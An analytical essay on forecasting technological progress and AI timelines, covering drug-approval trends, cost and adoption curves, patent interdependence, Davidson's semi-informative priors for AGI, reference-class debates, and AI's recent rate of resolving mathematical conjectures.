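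The decline stopped around 2010. Regulators had been approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year, and the number then roughly doubled. SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* gives totals of 50, 37, 55, 50 and 46 for the years from 2021 to 2025. But the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies do more work on rare diseases. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* reports that half of the 46 drugs approved in 2025 had a rare-disease designation. Genetics has helped most with rare diseases, because a disease with a simple genetic cause is easier to reproduce in the laboratory. So sequencing probably contributed to the recovery, but decades later and on a much smaller scale than the fall in its price would suggest.

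A compiler of trend lines could use the drug industry in 2025 as an example of either progress or decline, depending on the financial measure. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that the average cost of developing a drug rose from $2.23 billion in 2024 to $2.67 billion in 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *'Seismic shift' as obesity overtakes cancer for R&D returns*. But Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* reports that the forecast return on research at the 20 largest drug companies rose from 5.9% to 7.0% because of a few drugs for obesity and diabetes.

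Approvals per dollar is an imperfect measure too. It counts a vaccine that ends a pandemic and a marginally better cancer drug as one approval each, and regulators demand far more evidence than they did in the 1950s. But it is closer to what people want from medicine than the price of sequencing is. A trend in an input predicts the output only if that input is what limits the output.

### Solar modules and nuclear reactors

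Nearly every list of exponential technologies includes solar modules, but few include nuclear power, one of the 13 cost series that Farmer and Lafond excluded. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

The difference may come from how the two technologies are built. Factories make solar modules in enormous numbers, so manufacturers get constant practice and can test changes quickly. A reactor is a huge construction project, often with a new design or new safety rules since the last one. These reasons are easier to see in hindsight. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said people's children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". A list of promising energy technologies from that decade would surely have included nuclear power and might well have left out solar cells, which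 were then extremely expensive.

A broader measure, such as the total cost of supplying electricity, would include both technologies and the grid, and would show much slower progress than the price of solar modules. It is more relevant to claims about energy as a whole, although the module price is better for claims about solar panels.

### Yesterday's fastest curve

Selection can also make people too pessimistic. Those who argue that progress is slowing often point to Moore's law, crop yields or the speed of aircraft. These measures are famous because they once improved so quickly, so they are likely to look disappointing later even if technology as a whole hasn't slowed. This is regression to the mean. Exceptional results usually depend partly on temporary conditions, so later results tend to be closer to average.

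Imagine 100 technologies. In every decade ten of them, chosen by chance, improve by 40% a year while the other 90 improve by 5%, so the average is always 8.5%. An analyst picks the ten fastest technologies of the first decade and follows them into the second. On average only one of the ten will be lucky again, so the analyst's group now improves by

(1 × 40% + 9 × 5%) / 10 = 8.5%

The chart shows a fall from 40% to 8.5%, although the overall rate of progress hasn't changed. The chart omits nine of the technologies that are now improving rapidly, because nothing about them stood out when the analyst chose the measures.

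Actual improvement rates are more persistent than this. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts got better when they used longer records, which would be unlikely if each decade's rate were independent of the last. If five of the ten booms continued, the group's rate would fall to about 22%, which still looks like a serious slowdown. Regression to the mean is also only a tendency. For example, vaccines were already one of medicine's great successes when messenger-RNA vaccines brought another large advance in 2020.

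Scannell warns of the same effect in drug research. A company attracts attention after a big success, enters the analyst's data and then drifts back towards the industry average. Productivity among well-known companies can therefore decline even when industry-wide productivity doesn't. This problem affects the hundredfold fall in approvals per dollar much less, because that figure covers the whole industry.

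So slower progress in transistor density is weak evidence that technology in general is slowing down, for the same reason that its earlier speed was weak evidence about the overall pace.

### Counting technologies by what they are worth

Productivity statistics avoid the choice of curves, because they roughly weight each technology by its economic importance. If technologies that account for 1% of economic output improve by 30% a year and the other 99% by 1%, then average improvement is

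0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.29%

A simple average of one fast technology and one slow one would give 15.5%. The weights also change, because when something becomes very cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it, and further improvement then adds less to the total. The American slowdown after 1985, which is evidence against Kurzweil's claim of general acceleration, was measured with statistics of this kind.

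In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the number of researchers working on it, adjusted for pay. Doubling chip density every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth stayed about the same, so research productivity fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. A smooth exponential trend can therefore hide rapid growth in research effort.

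Some of the case studies in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", including chips and crop yields, are open to the objection about famous measures. The paper's figures for the whole American economy are much less open to it, and they also show research productivity falling steeply since the 1930s. That result fits poorly with Kurzweil's account, in which new knowledge keeps producing equally large improvements.

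The strongest reply is that these statistics lag. American factories began using electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners redesigned factories around the motors. If a new technology adds 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in its first year and its contribution doubles annually, it adds only 0.32 points in the sixth year and doesn't pass a full point until the eighth. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy would hide it for most of that time.

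Productivity data are therefore a poor test of whether AI has recently started an acceleration. An AI that could do most research would also change the meaning of Bloom's calculation, because the number of researchers would no longer depend on the number of people. One would expect slow growth in the past whether or not such an AI is coming.

### Pooling technologies that depend on each other

None of this means that technologies improve in isolation. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, tested whether progress in one field helps to predict progress in the fields that draw on it. They used nearly ten million American patents from 1836 to 2017, in about 650 domains, and treated citations as a record of where each domain gets its knowledge. In a simplified form, their model is

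gᵢ = aᵢ + β × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼgⱼ

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of patenting in domain i, and aᵢ is the part due to growth in that domain's own research effort. Wᵢⱼ is the share of domain i's citations that go to domain j, including citations to itself. β measures how strongly growth spreads through these citations.

In their example, β is 0.5 and each of two technologies draws half its knowledge from the other. Research effort grows by 2% a year in the first and 5% in the second. The links change the technologies' own growth rates from 2% and 5% to 2.75% and 4.25%. If growth in the first technology's research effort doubles to 4%, the second technology's growth rises to 4.75%, even though its own research effort still grows by 5%.

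In the actual data, β is 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 over ten. To check that this wasn't a coincidence, Pichler and colleagues kept the strength of each domain's links but pointed them at random domains. The correlation between a domain's growth and that of its randomly assigned neighbours then fell to around zero. For pooled forecasts, this suggests that other technologies can help, but an arbitrary collection of them won't.

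The researchers also fitted the model to data up to 2002, predicted yearly patent counts from 2003 to 2017, and compared its errors with those of standard forecasts that treated each domain separately. Using the links between domains reduced the average error by about 20 percentage points. When the model was given the neighbours' actual future growth, which no real forecaster would have, the reduction was 28 points. Without that future data, forecasts improved for 63% of domains but became significantly worse for 18%.

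Later work supports the general finding. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) analysed the text of 6.5 million patents and the network of links between sectors. A burst of invention in neighbouring sectors had a fairly quick effect. Stronger links between sectors acted more slowly but for longer, and in the long run the two mattered about equally.

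This is a better reason to pool trends than the fact that their lines all rise, and it gives a forecaster a way to choose which trends to pool. For AI, the obvious candidates are processors, memory and data networks, because AI developers depend on all of them. Solar panels and DNA sequencers would get weight only to the extent that AI research relies on them, which is probably not much.

However, this evidence is about patent counts, and a field can produce more patents without its products improving faster. Pichler and colleagues leave the connection between patenting and costs to future research. They also kept the list of domains fixed, so their model doesn't cover the emergence of breakthrough technologies.

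## Adoption curves of 120 mature technologies

Falling costs and rising patent counts don't show how widely people use a technology. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled records of use for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves have much the same shape. They name AI and renewable energy as fields that need forecasts of adoption, but they forecast only solar and wind power. Two of the co-authors, François Lafond and Doyne Farmer, also worked on the cost records. Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis contains an earlier version of the study, with the data and tests set out in full.

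### The shape that technologies share

On a logistic S-curve, the second half of the climb mirrors the first. Wagenvoort and colleagues found that adoption is lopsided: growth slows earlier and the approach to the ceiling takes longer. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which biologists devised to describe how animals grow, allows for this. Its growth rate is

growth rate = k × (1 − (Y/L)^β)

Here Y is current adoption, L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and β controls how early growth slows. With β = 1 this is the logistic curve. The researchers use β = 2/3 for every technology. A technology that starts growing at 30% a year then slows to 18% at a quarter of its ceiling and 11% at half. On a logistic curve, those rates would be 22.5% and 15%. With β = 2/3, the technology adds the most per year at about 46% of its ceiling. It takes about nine years to go from 10% to 50% of its ceiling,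 and more than ten to go from 50% to 90%.

This is complete pooling of the shape, because all 120 technologies share one β, though each keeps its own ceiling, speed and timing. When Wagenvoort let each technology have its own β, the central forecasts were about as accurate but the ranges around them became less reliable, probably because a single technology's record is too short to estimate its shape well.

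A common S-curve explains 93% of the variation after the researchers fit its ceiling, speed and timing to each record. This is a good fit, but adjusting those three numbers can make an S-curve match most records that rise and then flatten, and the study includes only such records. The researchers also fit the curve in hindsight, which is an easier test than forecasting.

### Forecasting from the first 5%

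The forecasting method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of values considered plausible before looking at the data, called a prior, and then updates it. All the technologies get the same loose prior, in which the most likely ceiling is 36 times current adoption. A computer generates a million possible sets of values for the curve, favouring those that fit both the data and the prior, and keeps 10,000. It extends each resulting curve into the future, adding random shocks. The median of these projections is the point forecast, and their spread gives the range.

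For the hindcasts, Wagenvoort and colleagues cut each record off at a given share of its eventual ceiling and forecast the rest. They report that point forecasts are typically within a factor of two, even from 5% adoption and decades ahead. The tables in the thesis are less flattering. They give the median error across technologies in logarithms, which convert to these factors:

| Adoption when the forecast starts | Bertalanffy–Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
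|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The thesis makes the same claim of accuracy within a factor of two alongside these numbers, apparently because it treats an error of 1 in the natural logarithm as an error of 100%, when such an error is a factor of 2.7. "Within a factor of two to three" would be safer for forecasts made at 5% of the final level, and is still useful accuracy for a quantity that will grow twentyfold. The Gompertz curve, an older and more lopsided S-curve, has smaller errors from 10% onwards, but its forecasts from early starting points are too low and their ranges are much too narrow.

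Only 68 of the 120 technologies had the five data points needed for a forecast at 5% of their eventual ceiling. Nobody at the time could have known they were at 5%, because they hadn't yet reached that ceiling. The hindcasts therefore show how accurate the method is at each stage, but a forecaster today can't be sure which stage a technology has reached.

The raw forecast ranges were too narrow, especially at the top, so the researchers stretched them. In the thesis, stretching the upper half of a forecast made at 5% adoption moves an outcome at twice the median to 3.8 times the median. The researchers chose the amount of stretching from the forecast errors of the 120 technologies, the same kind of pooling that Farmer and Lafond used for costs. Leaving out each technology in turn hardly changed this amount. Data simulated from the model needed almost no stretching, so the extra width reflects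 how real technologies depart from the model.

### Solar power in 2050

Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast that solar panels will supply about 85 petawatt-hours (PWh) of energy in 2050, with a 90% interval of 18 to 290. The median is about 45 times the 1.9 PWh that solar supplied in 2024, and roughly equals all the useful energy the world consumes today. The interval for wind is 4 to 17 PWh. They conclude that even the most aggressive scenarios from the main climate and energy bodies are too pessimistic about solar.

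The thesis estimates that solar is between 0.3% and 14% of the way to its ceiling. The interval is so wide because solar's growth still looks almost exponential. Growth in wind power has started to slow, so its ceiling is easier to estimate.

Researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden get a much lower forecast by using growth patterns across countries. They project that solar will supply about 20% of the world's electricity in 2050, according to North American Clean Energy's *Computational "Time Machine" Shows Solar and Wind On Track for 2°C Target*. World electricity generation would have to rise from 31 PWh in 2024 to 90 PWh for a 20% share to equal the bottom of the Oxford interval. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) also reports hindcasts in which measures of a technology's current phase of growth did better than fitted S-curve parameters. That doesn't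 settle which solar forecast is right, since the Oxford method does more than fit one curve. But both groups tested their methods on past data, and their forecasts still differ severalfold for a technology with decades of good records.

### From 1,362 series to 120

Wagenvoort started with 1,362 series from academic papers, government reports and public databases. About 50 of the final 120 come from HATCH, a database of historical technology adoption that covers things as different as vaccines, dishwashers and salt production. Another 25 or so come from CHAT, an older collection of records for individual countries. Where a source had no world total, Wagenvoort added up the country figures and counted missing entries as zero, which may understate early adoption.

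The 1,362 series describe only 339 different technologies, because many are the same technology in different countries.

| Step | Series left | Different technologies left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 1,362 | 339 |
| Cut off any phase of decline | 1,362 | 339 |
| Require at least ten data points | 958 | 290 |
| Require adoption above 80% of the estimated ceiling | 668 | 216 |
| Require five data points below 35% of the ceiling | 457 | 155 |
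| Keep one series per technology | 155 | 155 |
| Remove series with no plateau or poor data | 121 | 121 |
| Remove a near-duplicate | 120 | 120 |

The first step shortens data series but doesn't delete any. Steamships, for example, stay on the list, but their data stops when newer ships began to replace them. The study therefore describes how technologies rise but doesn't model how they disappear.

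Requiring a complete S-curve makes sense for testing forecasts, because nobody can check a forecast of a ceiling that a technology hasn't reached. It also excludes both technologies that are still growing quickly and technologies that never caught on. After inspecting the curves by eye, Wagenvoort removed satellite launches, high-speed rail, lithium-ion batteries, and carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories, because they showed no sign of levelling off. All four had passed the automatic test, because the fitting software had placed them above 80% of their ceilings.

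Wagenvoort and colleagues admit to an "inevitable bias toward historically successful technologies". To check how much their choices mattered, they put back the series they had removed in the last two steps and repeated the hindcasts on 154 technologies. The errors were similar, and the ranges had to be widened about as much. This is good evidence that a few judgement calls didn't produce the result. The check can't measure the effect of leaving out technologies that failed early, because most of those never entered the databases or had too few data points to pass the second step.

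Nuclear power is one example of a technology that grew less than the method forecast. Using data up to 1974, the method's median forecast for nuclear energy in 2024 is about 11,000 terawatt-hours. This is more than four times the actual figure, which is inside the 95% range but near the bottom. Wagenvoort chose this case because it was difficult. By 1984, the slowdown was visible enough for the forecast to be reasonable.

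Nuclear power at least spread to many countries, but the list leaves out technologies that stalled early, which creates survivorship bias. If most new technologies stall, the typical one hardly grows, however much the survivors grew. The study estimates how a technology will spread if it follows an S-curve to the end, and the thesis explicitly states this assumption. A forecaster has to estimate separately the chance that a new technology will complete the curve.

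### Fitted ceilings usually come out too low

The trouble with lithium-ion batteries and satellite launches is an example of a wider problem, which Wagenvoort studied with simulations. He generated 10,000 S-curves with known ceilings and random noise, then fitted each one using only its early part. Each fit used 50 yearly data points, more than most real records have.

When curves were fitted to data up to 5% of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was 0.4 times the true one by one standard method and 0.7 times by another. Under the first method, a technology at 5% of its ceiling appears to be at 12.5%, so a forecaster would expect eightfold growth instead of twentyfold and would put the year of fastest growth about seven years away instead of ten. The bias lasted until 30% to 40% of the curve was visible. The second method's estimates also varied widely, with the middle half ranging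 from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling.

Growth rate estimates were roughly right throughout. The ceiling affects early data so little that noise largely determines its fitted value. The same bias appeared with other kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve. Wagenvoort suggests that this bias helps explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

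He also tests a correction that simulates many curves with the estimated growth and noise, measures how far their fitted ceilings fall short, and scales the original estimate up by the same factor. This worked well in simulations with little noise but less well with more noise, and the solar data are about five times as noisy as his main simulations. The Bayesian method instead uses a prior that allows for very high ceilings. Its forecasts from 5% adoption are only about 7% too low at the median, but from 50% they are about 35% too high, so the prior seems to overcorrect once a technology is well established.

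The bias in fitted ceilings matters for claims that AI progress is about to level off. The 120 adoption records may be a poor guide to AI capability, but the bias comes from the fitting and would appear whatever the curve measured. If AI capability is in the early part of an S-curve, a standard fit will usually place the plateau too low and too soon. Checking what fraction of the curve is already visible doesn't help, because that fraction depends on the unknown ceiling.

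A fitted plateau just above today's level is therefore weak evidence that a real plateau is coming. But the simulations give no reason to think that AI will avoid one, and a fit would estimate the ceiling fairly accurately if the trend had already passed 40% of it. Specific evidence, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would be much stronger evidence of a slowdown than the shape of the line.

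### Not every technology spreads along an S-curve

Earlier research found much less regularity. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) studied about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and concluded that adoption is not logistic when measured by how intensively people use a technology. For example, the number of telephone calls can keep rising after every home has a telephone.

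Comin and colleagues' finding disagrees with the Oxford result less than it seems to. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve already departs from the logistic one. More importantly, 78 of the 120 Oxford records measure amounts, such as tonnes or kilometres of track, and they fit the common curve about as well as the 42 that measure shares. But the filter kept those 78 because they had levelled off, and Comin and colleagues' finding is a warning about the records that hadn't. Tankwa, Vazquez Bassat and colleagues (2025), in *Technological progress at national level*, by contrast, favour the logistic curve as a robust, simple model for 27 sets of national data that they chose for good coverage. How regular adoption looks seems to depend a good deal on which records researchers accept.

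Technologies whose adoption curves share a shape can still spread at different speeds. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) finds that cost affects speed, as do technological, political and other characteristics, and that speed differs between places as well as technologies. The Oxford model includes none of these factors. It estimates a technology's speed almost entirely from that technology's own record, so data on canals and mobile phones contribute very little to an estimate of how fast people will take up AI.

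The Oxford records seem to show newer technologies being adopted faster. Wagenvoort and colleagues warn that their filter for mature technologies could produce some of this. Suppose that in every era half of all technologies take 20 years to mature and half take 60. Both halves of those introduced in 1900 are on the list by now, with an average of 40 years. Only the fast half of those introduced in 1990 can be on it, with an average of 20 years. Adoption then appears to have become twice as fast, even though the mix of fast and slow technologies is the same.

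In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo report that the delay before countries adopt a technology fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Part of that fall could arise because no technology from this century has existed long enough to be adopted 50 years late. But the fall is large, and digital products spread more easily than railways. They also find that developing economies use technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do, so early adoption doesn't guarantee heavy use.

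### Using AI and improving it

The World Intellectual Property Organization's *How do new technologies diffuse?* defines diffusion as the spread of a new technology across firms, industries and economies as more users adopt it. An AI timeline is a forecast of capability, or what the technology can do, so adoption curves don't directly supply one. The share of firms that use AI could rise from 5% to 80% without AI systems getting any better, and a laboratory could build AGI before anyone outside had used it. Like the cost records, adoption curves begin after someone has made the technology work.

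The Oxford method could be a reasonable way to forecast how many people or firms will use AI, if the forecaster sticks to one measure. A fixed ceiling may still be a problem. In hindcasts for natural gas and hydropower, actual output rose above the forecast range because total demand for energy kept growing by about 2% a year. The problem could be worse for AI, because each improvement in capability gives people more to use it for. The share of firms using AI has a natural limit, so it would be easier to forecast than total use.

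Adoption can affect capability too, because customers' payments help fund the computers and research behind the next systems. To predict an AGI date from adoption, a forecaster would also need to know how much each user pays, how much of that money goes into research and how much that research improves capability. The forecaster can't learn any of this from data on canals and mobile phones.

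## Base rates from past inventions and conjectures applied to human-level AI

A forecaster can estimate when a technology will first work, rather than how it will later get cheaper or spread, by pooling data on how long people took to reach other difficult goals. Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did this for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defines AGI as a program or set of programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

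Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort researchers have put in and that they haven't built AGI, but nothing about what their programs can do. Davidson's central estimate is that in 2021 this person should have given AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, and he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible. The most important number in his calculation comes from evidence outside AI, unlike in Kurzweil's forecast.

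### What 64 years of failure do to the odds

The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. Applied to AGI, it treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the outset that every value of that chance is equally likely. This implies a 50% chance of achieving AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Even after 64 years without success, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

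Davidson replaces the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, f. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (1/f + n)

A forecaster who sets f = 1/300 starts as if they had already seen one success in 300 tries, and each real failure adds another try. After 64 failures, the chance of success on the next try is 1/364. It has fallen by less than a fifth, because a forecaster who already expected a long project learns little from 64 failures.

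To get the chance of success over 16 years, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of success is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%. For m years the same cancellation gives

m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

The answer depends heavily on f and, when f is high, on the year in which the count of failures begins. Davidson gives these chances of AGI by 2036:

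| First-year chance | Count from 2000 | Count from 1956 | Count from 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The argument for starting in 2000 is that computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around then, and the argument for 1650 is that philosophers were beginning to describe rational thought as a system of symbols. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives about 0.2%, but a year in antiquity brought far less technological progress than a modern one. When Davidson weights years by progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as about 139 modern years, and the 1/300 estimate falls only to 3.1%.

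Under all these variations, decades of failed attempts to build AGI rule out great confidence that it is close, but they don't justify a very low probability. The failures alone therefore don't support the common argument that AGI must be a long way off. Someone who arrives at 1% must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take many centuries.

Oddly, though, the rule pushes the median date for AGI back by two years for every year that passes without it. With f = 1/300, the median was 2255 when research began and 2383 after 64 years without success. By the end of 2026, with 70 failed years and ten left, the chance of AGI by 2036 has dropped from 4.2% to 2.6%. By design, the calculation excludes AI's enormous improvement over that time, which Davidson acknowledges some readers will consider the most important evidence. He also calculated that his 8% would fall to 4.6% if 2025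 passed without AGI, as it now has.

### Four classes, four first-year chances

To choose f, Davidson uses four reference classes. The third column below converts each first-year chance with the formula above, counting from 1956.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious scientific field | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most |
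| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or on a stricter view 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or 4.2% | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

The second class is a check on the method. If scientific fields are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each has a high yearly chance of being developed, several should arrive every decade, which is more than anyone should expect. The third class relies on two past transformations, and Davidson concedes that neither may have been comparable to AGI.

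He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, without using a formula. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

Survivorship bias affects the reference class Davidson trusts most, because his list of 11 scientific and technological achievements leaves out goals that were never reached. The median completion time on the list is 75 years. A 50% chance of success within 75 years implies that f, the chance of success in the first year of trying, is 1/76, which gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. If scientists also pursued one equally ambitious goal without success for each achievement on the list, only a quarter of all the goals succeeded within 75 years. In that case f falls to 1/226 and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 5.2%. With three failures for every success, the chance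 is 2.6%. Nobody has counted the failures, but Davidson's cautious figure of 1/300 for f is an attempt to allow for them.

His reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Another was the time between first imagining a technology and building it, which for flight runs from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Both would probably imply a lower first-year chance.

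A forecaster who can't choose between values of f can average the forecasts they give, but must first reweight the values to account for the failures so far. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. Averaging the three forecasts with those weights gives a 9.5% chance of success by 2036. But the chance of 64 straight failures was 12% under 1/10, 61% under 1/100 and 94% under 1/1,000. Updating on those failures cuts the weight on 1/10 from a third to 7% and lowers the average to 5.4%.

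### Counting researchers and computers instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, since a field with ten thousand researchers should get further in a year than one with ten. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in all the AI research done so far. He takes 4.3% a year, the average growth of the American research workforce since 1930, as normal, and estimates that AI research grows by about 11%. At that pace, one year of AI research contains about as many 1% steps as two and a half normal years. The 64 failed years become 159 and the next 16 become 40:

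40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) = 8%

This is twice the estimate based on calendar years. More research effort also means more past failed trials, but with f this low, the extra future trials affect the estimate more.

The version based on computation defines a trial as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Its central estimate is 15%, partly because computing gets cheaper and developers spend more on it. The estimate is also higher because the count starts only when an AI system could first match estimates of the computation in a human brain, so this version relies on claims about biology that the others don't need. The final 8% comes from giving each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

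So the classes from outside AI supply a figure of about 4%, and facts about AI's own inputs raise it to 8% or 15%.

Some critics reject the idea of trials. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, which explains the framework, commented that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" for AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of coin tosses, but replies that people can judge the resulting distribution directly, without believing in trials. For example, they can consider whether AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within the first 100 years of effort, which is what f = 1/300 implies.

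Davidson's reply works for the general shape of the forecast but not for its early years. The rule makes the first year of research the most likely year for success, although AGI was surely more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. To correct this, he tried models in which AGI requires several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success within 100 years the same. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because these models shift probability from the early years to later ones.

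Davidson's method also hasn't been tested against past outcomes, whereas Farmer and Lafond checked thousands of forecasts this way. As future work, he would like to see whether it gives sensible probabilities for the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter. Whether human-level AI arrives by 2036 won't tell us much about the method by itself, since an 8% forecast is compatible with either result.

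### What counts as an "outside view"

Forecasters often call this kind of reasoning the outside view. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that they should drop the phrase. It originally meant predicting from the statistics of similar cases and ignoring the details of the case at hand. He had also heard people use it for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

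Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class. The other uses benefit from the good reputation of reference-class forecasting, so an intuition that AGI sounds weird can pass for a statistical finding. He doesn't object to any of these methods and asks only that people name the one they are using. He cites Davidson's four classes as a case where the phrase did refer to reference classes.

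The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" instead. To prevent this, he proposed that a forecast should count as an analogy if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. In his view, the experiments that favour the outside view involve new cases of the same kind as the past ones, such as predicting how late you will buy Christmas presents from how late you bought them in earlier years. Kokotajlo agreed and added analogy to his list as a separate method with lower standards.

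Mathematical conjectures clearly fail Yudkowsky's test as a reference class for AGI, because they are all statements awaiting a proof or a counterexample and AGI is not. Davidson's class of ambitious scientific goals does better, but partly because its members are so varied. A class that ranges across medicine, transport and physics could include almost anything, and its members' completion times will also vary widely. A forecaster can always pass the test by choosing a looser class, but will learn less from it.

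One reply to Yudkowsky was that the difference is a matter of degree. Even the Christmas shopper has to assume that this year is like the last ten, and could have used the last three or a whole lifetime instead. Since every forecast relies on some comparison, stating the reference class at least lets other people dispute the choice. Reviewers of *Taboo "Outside View"* also defended the phrase "outside view". One found it useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms, without implying that either is better.

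Davidson defends using several classes by arguing that many weak arguments, each from a different class, can together narrow the range of reasonable answers. That is right if their errors are largely independent. His four classes draw on different facts, but one person selected, interpreted and weighted them. He also says he chose them because he could extract a number from each, not because they most resemble AGI. If their errors have an average correlation of 0.5, the four classes count as 1.6 independent ones under the earlier formula for trend lines. Using several is still better than using one, if only because the range from 0.5% to 12% shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of class.

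### Regrouping railways

The choice of class matters even where forecasters have plenty of similar cases. Governments use reference class forecasting to correct the optimism of planners of large projects. If four out of five past projects overran their budgets by no more than 40%, a planner who wants to be 80% sure of having enough money adds 40%. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that this practice has spread but questions remain about its validity and limits.

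Planners usually group transit projects by official labels such as light rail, metro and heavy rail. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026) instead groups American mass transit projects by physical features, including track length, number of stations, how much of the line ran underground, and the trains. A clustering program formed the groups without data on costs or delays, so they couldn't have been chosen to suit a conclusion. Regrouping the projects changed the extra money and time that reference class forecasting recommended, as well as the spread of outcomes within each group. The summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large these changes were. The paper recommends trying several groupings and publishing the effect of each, rather than abandoning the method.

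All of those projects were railways or similar, in one country, with known final costs. No AGI has been built, and there is no agreement on which features to use when comparing it with anything else. The choice of reference class should therefore matter more for AGI, and in Davidson's table it changes the answer more than twentyfold.

### Conjectures that used to stand for a century

The figure of 1/170 for mathematics comes from Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page on the AI Impacts site. Researchers there collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled, and updated the list in 2020. They used both solved and unsolved conjectures to estimate what share remained open a given number of years after being posed. The shares fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so mathematicians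 settle about 0.6% of open conjectures each year.

Bergal warns that Wikipedia lists only conjectures that people remember. Mathematicians may forget old unsolved ones, which would make the rate at which conjectures are solved look too high, and may remember the hardest ones best, which would make it look too low. Still, Davidson considered these the best data for any of his reference classes.

The rate then rose abruptly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of results from AI. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025. That earlier average of less than one a year from a list of 100 fits Bergal's estimate well. At 0.6% a year, the expected number of solutions in six months was about 0.3. If the same share of the remaining problems continued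 to be solved every six months, half of them would be solved in about 11 months instead of 117 years.

AI's recent rate of solving open problems may not continue, since the problems it solves first are probably those that suit it best. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) provides a broader denominator. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to a model. It classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of everything the model tried, or roughly what Bergal's rate would produce in ten years. The release also included 90 problems, or 18%, from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important. So even the new base rate depends on the class of problems: 6% of those posed in one project, 18% of one list of important ones, and 32% of the most discussed ones over six months.

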